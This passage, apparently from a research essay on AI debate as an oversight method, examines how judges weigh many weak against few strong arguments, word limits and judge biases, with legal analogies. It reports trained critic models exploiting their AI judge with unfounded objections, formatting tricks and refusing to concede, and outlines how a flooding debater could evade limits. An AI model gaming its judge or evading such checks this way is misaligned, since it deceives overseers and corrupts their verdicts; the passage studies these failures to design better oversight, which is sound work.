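The right answer is 5. The walk takes one move to reach the first outer point, one to return to the centre, and on average three more to reach the other. The program was wrong, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the judge relied on a counterexample that contained a mistake and apparently did not check it. A specific counterexample deserves more weight than a list of vague doubts only if somebody checks it.

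Weak objections can also undermine a strong one. Arcadia Alignment's critics could not reason privately before speaking, so they often raised several supposed flaws before finding a real one. The group reports that by then the judge had become very suspicious of the critic. It did not measure how often this changed a verdict. A critic that could test its objections privately might have given the real flaw first and left out the rest.

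### The experiment nobody here ran

None of these studies varied the number of arguments while keeping their quality fixed. Khan and colleagues came closest by varying length, but a longer argument may contain more points, better points or only more words. The experiments show that judges often reach the right answer under tight limits, but not how many weak arguments it takes to outweigh a strong one in a judge's mind, or whether that number is the right one.

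A direct test would give every judge the same question, with one strong argument on one side and a varying number of weak arguments, *k*, on the other. Researchers could generate many invented battery reports by computer so that they know the correct verdict for each. A coin toss would decide whether each additive works. The weak observations and the outside test would then follow the same probabilities as in the battery case, giving them likelihood ratios of 1.5 and 20 respectively.

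A second group of judges would first rate the strength of each argument on its own. Researchers would keep only the arguments rated at about their true strength, so that a later mistake could not come from misreading a single argument. They would then vary whether the weak observations came from separate batches or from one batch whose quality determined all of them. The table shows what three kinds of judge would conclude, starting from even odds.

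| Number of weak arguments | Correct odds, separate batches | Correct odds, one batch | A judge who counts arguments | A judge who looks only at the strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 to 1 against | 13 to 1 against | Undecided | Against |
| 4 | 4 to 1 against | 13 to 1 against | For | Against |
| 8 | 1.3 to 1 for | 13 to 1 against | For | Against |
| 12 | 6.5 to 1 for | 13 to 1 against | For | Against |

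The row with four arguments would identify judges who decide by counting arguments, and the row with twelve would identify judges who look only at the strongest one. Comparing the two middle columns would show whether judges notice when arguments overlap. Researchers should ask judges for a probability as well as a verdict, since a judge can pick the right side with far too much confidence.

Researchers would also have to vary reading time, perhaps giving some judges two minutes and others ten. If only the hurried judges count arguments instead of weighing them, the problem is haste, but if both groups do, more time will not solve it. Another condition would make one weak argument as long as twelve, to separate the effect of number from that of length. Researchers should also randomize the order of the two sides.

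Four values of *k*, two kinds of overlap and two reading times make 16 combinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift in verdicts from 40% to 60% between any two combinations, researchers would need about 97 judgements for each, or roughly 1,550 in total. Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 human judgements, so a study of this size is feasible. The first version could use fixed transcripts. A second could add live debaters, who would choose what to answer and might present twelve weak arguments in ways the researchers had not thought of.

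## Limiting how much each side may say

A judge has to deal with whatever the debaters produce, but the designer of a debate can limit how much they say. A limit saves the judge time, but it can also stop an honest debater from making its case.

### Word limits in debate training

The most direct evidence comes from training runs by Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems, with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level but soon passed it, so the judge was then marking the work of a model that was better at the problems than it was.

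The researchers knew the right answers and used them to measure accuracy. They compared three sources of reward:

| Source of reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 3 | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique (debate) | 4 | 74.7% |
| A program compares the answer with the true one | 1 | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed (74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6), or about 45%, of the gap between an AI judge's rewards and rewards based on the truth. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate really has the higher peak, but warn that this is overconfident. Their calculation treats several attempts at the same question as independent, which is like counting nine observations of one batch as nine separate arguments.

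With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued, whereas without one it fell while the judge's approval kept rising. This difference matters more than the higher peak, because a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't simply stop training at that point.

These results depended on limiting the critic's visible critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, though it could reason privately at any length. The prompt stated the limit, which varied by run, and the critic lost reward in proportion to any excess. In preliminary runs without limits, the critic won almost every debate and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless the rules restrict the players.

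The main runs do not show which word limit is best. The debate figure pools one run at each limit with a fourth run that used a different prompt, and the researchers report similar accuracy in all four. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy stayed about the same.

Telling the critic to be brief and fair was not enough. One version of its prompt told it to give the single error that changed the answer, leave out minor issues, and confirm correct solutions. But the critic earned reward only when the judge voted against the solution. By late in training, it rarely conceded and often complained about ambiguous wording in the problem. It behaved the same way under a prompt that openly asked for the strongest case against the solution. A designer who wants debaters to keep to their best point has to reward them for doing so.

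### What the limits cost

Kenton and colleagues say that word limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error in enough depth. They add in their blog post that the judge could then miss such errors. They would prefer rules that let the critic say more without letting it exploit the judge, or a judge strong enough not to need the limits.

A critic can explain some real errors within a short word limit. In one debate with a 100-word limit, the solver had to find the smallest value of an expression and gave its value at the edge of a range. The critic replied that no three positive numbers could reach that edge, because the equation they had to satisfy has only one real solution there. The judge checked this and correctly rejected the answer. But a refutation that takes 60 words, as in the earlier example of flooding, does not fit within a 50-word limit, and only two fit within 150.

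Letting the solver reply can help when the judge is weak. In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues switched off the judge's reasoning and limited its answers to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mainly on false claims about the solution, which easily swayed the judge. When the solver could reply, the judge's verdicts became more reliable, and the solver became almost as accurate as it had been with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, replies did not help in preliminary runs. A designer with a weak judge might therefore do better to allow a reply than a longer critique, although the team did not compare the two.

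Kenton and colleagues describe a less reassuring result from concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI as the judge. The solver's answers became more accurate, but the judge's decisions got worse because the critic learned to make harsh, unfounded objections that the judge accepted.

Both can happen at once because training rewards a solver for doing better than its other attempts. Suppose a misled judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. A correct solution is still four times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so training still favors correct solutions. But anyone who relied on the judge's verdicts would reject 80% of the correct solutions. That may be acceptable to a developer who only wants a better solver, but not to someone who needs a verdict on the battery report.

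The two studies used different models and problems, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of word limits. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its problems before training. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues artificially weakened the model by shortening its reasoning.

### Judges that prefer short answers

A word limit makes most sense if the judge overrates long arguments, and many AI judges do. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites findings from 2023 and 2024 that GPT-4, used as a judge, tended to favour longer answers even when quality was comparable. It also cites a 2024 analysis arguing that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information, so part of the preference may be reasonable.

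*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs of answers that deserved a tie. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the two answers had the same content, but one was plain prose and the other used headings, bullet points and similar formatting. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model favoured the longer or the formatted answer.

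| Judge | Preference for length | Preference for formatting |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Claude Sonnet 4's preference for short answers is a difference of only six pairs out of 50. None of these models is current, so a designer would have to repeat the test on the judge they plan to use.

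Formatting mattered more than length for four of the five models. Two people who judged 30 of the formatting pairs chose the formatted answer 57% of the time on average, while four of the models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. A word limit doesn't reduce this bias, and in the DeepMind runs, critics with a word limit started using bold type and capital letters. The designer can remove that advantage, with very little harm to an honest debater, by converting every speech to plain text before the judge reads it.

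Correcting a judge's bias toward long answers can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) studied five reward models, which score answers during training. For each school mathematics problem in a set, they produced a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (about 170 words on average) and a wordier correct answer (about 480 words). A fair model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often, whether the correct answer is short or long.

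An older model favoured the wordy version. Several newer models, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that bias, penalised it and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct one. If one of these newer models judged the battery debate, the length of A's twelve arguments could itself count against A. A strict word limit would then protect A as well as B, by keeping A's case short enough for the judge to treat fairly.

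Fein and colleagues found the pattern of internal activity that distinguished wordy answers from concise ones. Removing it reduced the bias in both directions without making the models less accurate. Where this works, a designer can correct the judge's bias and let the debaters say more.

### Repetition and weak points in court

Courts have long had to limit how much the parties say. Federal Rule of Evidence 403 lets a US judge exclude relevant evidence when certain dangers, including wasted time and needlessly cumulative evidence, substantially outweigh its value. Evidence is cumulative when it repeats what other evidence already shows, so the term does not cover independent arguments that each add something.

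A judge applying this rule to the battery debate might hear two of the nine observations from A's single batch and exclude the other seven. The rule would give no such reason to exclude the three arguments from other sources. Limiting overlap is better than limiting the length of the list, but the judge has to know which arguments overlap before excluding any.

Appeal courts limit length directly. Rule 32 of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure allows a main brief either 30 pages or 13,000 words, so lawyers have to choose which points to make. In *Jones v. Barnes* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a defendant has no constitutional right to make a court-appointed lawyer press every reasonable point the defendant wants to raise. The official summary of the decision says that experienced advocates stress the importance of "winnowing out weaker arguments" and concentrating on one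 central issue, or at most a few. It adds that this choice had become more important because most courts strictly limited oral argument and many limited the length of briefs.

Justice Brennan dissented. According to an abstract published by NCJRS, a US government criminal justice reference service, he objected that the majority disregarded equality and individual autonomy. A defendant who can pay for a lawyer can look for one who will raise a particular point, while a poor defendant may have to accept someone else's opinion that the point is weak. An AI debater has no comparable right to be heard, but the people who rely on the verdict have an interest in the arguments it leaves out.

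The advice to drop weaker arguments suits appeals because one argument can often win the case on its own. A defendant who shows one serious legal error may win a new trial, so arguing a fifth, doubtful error adds little and takes space from the best argument. In the battery debate, A's arguments accumulate, and none would be enough alone. If A kept only its three best arguments, their combined ratio would be about 3.4 against B's 20.

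Judges in US patent trials often limit the number of points as well. They may order the patent owner to choose a few patent claims (the numbered statements that define what a patent covers) and the accused infringer to choose a few earlier publications to use against those claims. The parties often narrow their lists in two stages, so that they make the final choice after seeing more of the other side's case. In a debate, A could similarly list all twelve arguments in a line each, B would say which ones it disputes, and A would then choose which to develop.

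### Ranking challenges to a patent

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has dealt with a problem similar to flooding. Anyone who thinks a granted patent is invalid can petition the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to review it, in a procedure called inter partes review. Some challengers file several petitions against the same patent at about the same time.

According to the USPTO's *Trial Practice Guide*, one petition should be enough in most situations, two should be rare, and three or more are unlikely to be appropriate. A challenger who files more than one should rank them in the order the Board should consider them, and explain how they differ and why the differences matter. If the explanation is a separate document, it can be at most five pages. The patent owner gets the same space to reply, and can concede a point to make an extra petition unnecessary.

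That last option would be useful in an AI debate. If B accepts that the treated cells ran cooler, A doesn't have to prove it and can use those words to explain why it matters.

A 2019 dispute between Comcast and Rovi Guides shows both the strength and the weakness of ranking. Mondaq's *PTAB Holds the Line on Parallel Petitions Challenging the Same Patent* describes how Comcast ranked six petitions, and the Board accepted the first and refused the other five. But for each of the patent's main claims, the accepted petition contained seven different arguments that the invention was obvious. The Board has to accept or refuse all the challenges in a petition together, so it could not keep only the best of these. Limiting the number of petitions gives a challenger a reason to put more arguments into each one.

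A January 2026 decision, *PacifiCorp v. Birchtech*, made the limit stricter. The case involved two petitions against each patent, which relied on different priority dates. (The priority date determines which earlier publications count against a patent.) Under the guide, a disagreement about the priority date may justify more than one petition (quoted in Jones, Aggarwal and Subramanian, *Pruning the Branches*, 2026). Even so, the head of the office told the Board to accept at most one petition per patent and to settle the date itself if necessary. According to WilmerHale's *PTAB/USPTO Update* (2026), the decision is precedential, so later Board panels have to follow it.

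The request for a ranking is still guidance, not a formal rule. In October 2025, USPTO withdrew a 2024 proposal to revise its rules for these reviews (USPTO, 2025) and proposed different changes the same day. Law360's *USPTO Plan To Limit AIA Reviews Is In White House's Hands* reports that a White House agency has been examining the office's proposed limits on patent challenges. The people who apply the guidance have also changed. For about a year, the office's director decided which petitions to accept. Quinn (2026), in *Squires Returns Merits-Based Institution to PTAB Judges*, reports that on November 16, 2026, panels of the Board resumed deciding whether petitions are strong enough.

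As with errors on appeal, one successful argument can often be enough to cancel a patent claim, so the Board can look at the best petition first and ignore the others without losing much. A judge who treated A's arguments this way would weigh only one of them, with a ratio of 1.5, against B's 20 and reject the report at odds of 13 to 1.

### When equal limits hide an imbalance

Setting the same limit on the number of arguments for both sides can hide which side has more evidence, even though it looks fair. In the earlier example, 18 of the 30 measurements count against the additive and 12 count in its favour. If each side may present only 12, the result is a tie, although the full record gives odds of 11 to 1 against the additive.

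The table shows what a judge would conclude by multiplying the ratios of everything the debaters cite. The middle column covers the original battery debate, with twelve independent arguments for A and one repeat test for B.

| Limit for each side | Twelve weak arguments against one strong one | 18 measurements against 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 to 1 against the report | Even |
| 8 | 1.3 to 1 for | Even |
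| 12 | 6.5 to 1 for | Even |
| 15 | 6.5 to 1 for | 3.4 to 1 against |
| 18 | 6.5 to 1 for | 11 to 1 against |

In the middle column, where each of A's twelve arguments has a ratio of 1.5, B wins under any limit below eight, even if all twelve are sound. In the last column, any limit of twelve or less completely hides the imbalance, because the shorter list has twelve arguments. A designer rarely knows these numbers in advance.

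The designer can avoid most of this loss by treating a total, such as 18 unfavourable measurements out of 30, as one argument. This works for measurements that the debaters can count, but not for twelve different kinds of evidence about a battery.

### What a flooder does next

Any limit changes how debaters behave, so the designer has to predict how a flooder would get around it.

Under a word limit, a flooder shortens its claims. It can fit ten 15-word assertions into 150 words, while an opponent with the same limit can properly refute only two. The limit also makes the honest debater cut the explanations that distinguish its arguments from bare assertions. The designer could instead give the opponent more words, such as 60 for each claim it disputes. Answering all ten would take 600 words, which the judge could read in about three minutes. But the opponent could then become the flooder,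 as the critic did in the DeepMind runs, so each answer needs its own limit and must address the claim it names.

If the rules limit the number of arguments, a flooder bundles several into one, as Comcast's first petition did. For example, a flooder might present five unrelated observations under the heading "the treated cells behaved differently". To prevent this, the designer can define an argument as something that a single fact could defeat. Those five observations would then count as five arguments, while the nine from A's batch would count as one, which is close to how the judge should treat them anyway. An honest debater still loses every independent argument beyond the limit, which is the most serious drawback when its case depends on many arguments adding up.

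Requiring debaters to rank their arguments makes each one commit to its best. A debater with one sound argument and eleven worthless ones will rank the sound one first. If the judge checks only that argument, the debater passes and the worthless ones stay in the debate. Checking one more argument, chosen at random from the other eleven, would expose the padding. If only three of those eleven were worthless, a single extra check would find one 27% of the time.

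Having to rank its arguments does an honest debater little harm if the judge uses the order only to decide what to read first, but the debater loses most of its case if the judge ignores every argument after the first. The rules should also allow ties, because a debater with twelve equally weak arguments would otherwise have to invent an order.

A limit or a ranking treats sound and worthless arguments alike. It helps only by giving the judge and the opponent more time to check each argument. A penalty for false claims instead depends on whether a claim is true, so it can fail if the judge cannot tell.

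Suppose a debater gains 1 point for each claim the judge accepts and loses *p* points for each claim the judge declares false. Let *d* be the chance that the judge recognises a false claim, and *e* the chance that the judge wrongly declares a true claim false. A false claim loses points on average if

p > (1 − d) ÷ d

and a true claim still gains points on average if

p < (1 − e) ÷ e

The penalty has to satisfy both conditions.

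| Judge | Recognises false claims | Rejects true claims | Penalties that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 80% | 10% | Between 0.25 and 9 points |
| Weak | 30% | 25% | Between 2.3 and 3 points |
| Easily swayed by accusations | 40% | 50% | None |

With a careful judge, the designer can choose almost any moderate penalty. With a weak judge, a penalty slightly too low makes false claims worth making, and one slightly too high makes true claims too risky. The third judge rejects true claims more often than false ones, so no penalty can help. A judge could end up doing this if a critic learned to make unfounded accusations and the judge believed them. False accusations should therefore carry the same penalty as other false claims.

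A debater who floods the judge with weak arguments can best respond to a penalty for false claims by saying things that nobody can show to be false. It might call the results "promising", or make true observations that have almost no bearing on the report. The designer can counter this by making debaters state a likelihood ratio for each argument and penalising clear exaggeration. But an honest debater also loses points for innocent mistakes, and may leave out true but uncertain evidence to avoid the risk.

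The tools have different weaknesses, so a designer can combine them. In the battery debate, A could list all twelve arguments in 15 words each, with a claimed ratio for each and a ranking that allows ties. B would get 60 words for its repeat test and 60 for each of up to five objections, any of which could cover a whole group of arguments. The judge would read at most 540 words in under three minutes, leaving at least seven minutes for checking. Both sides would face penalties for false claims. A could still list twelve accurate observations of one unusual batch, so B would also need the agent's log to discover that the observations share a source.
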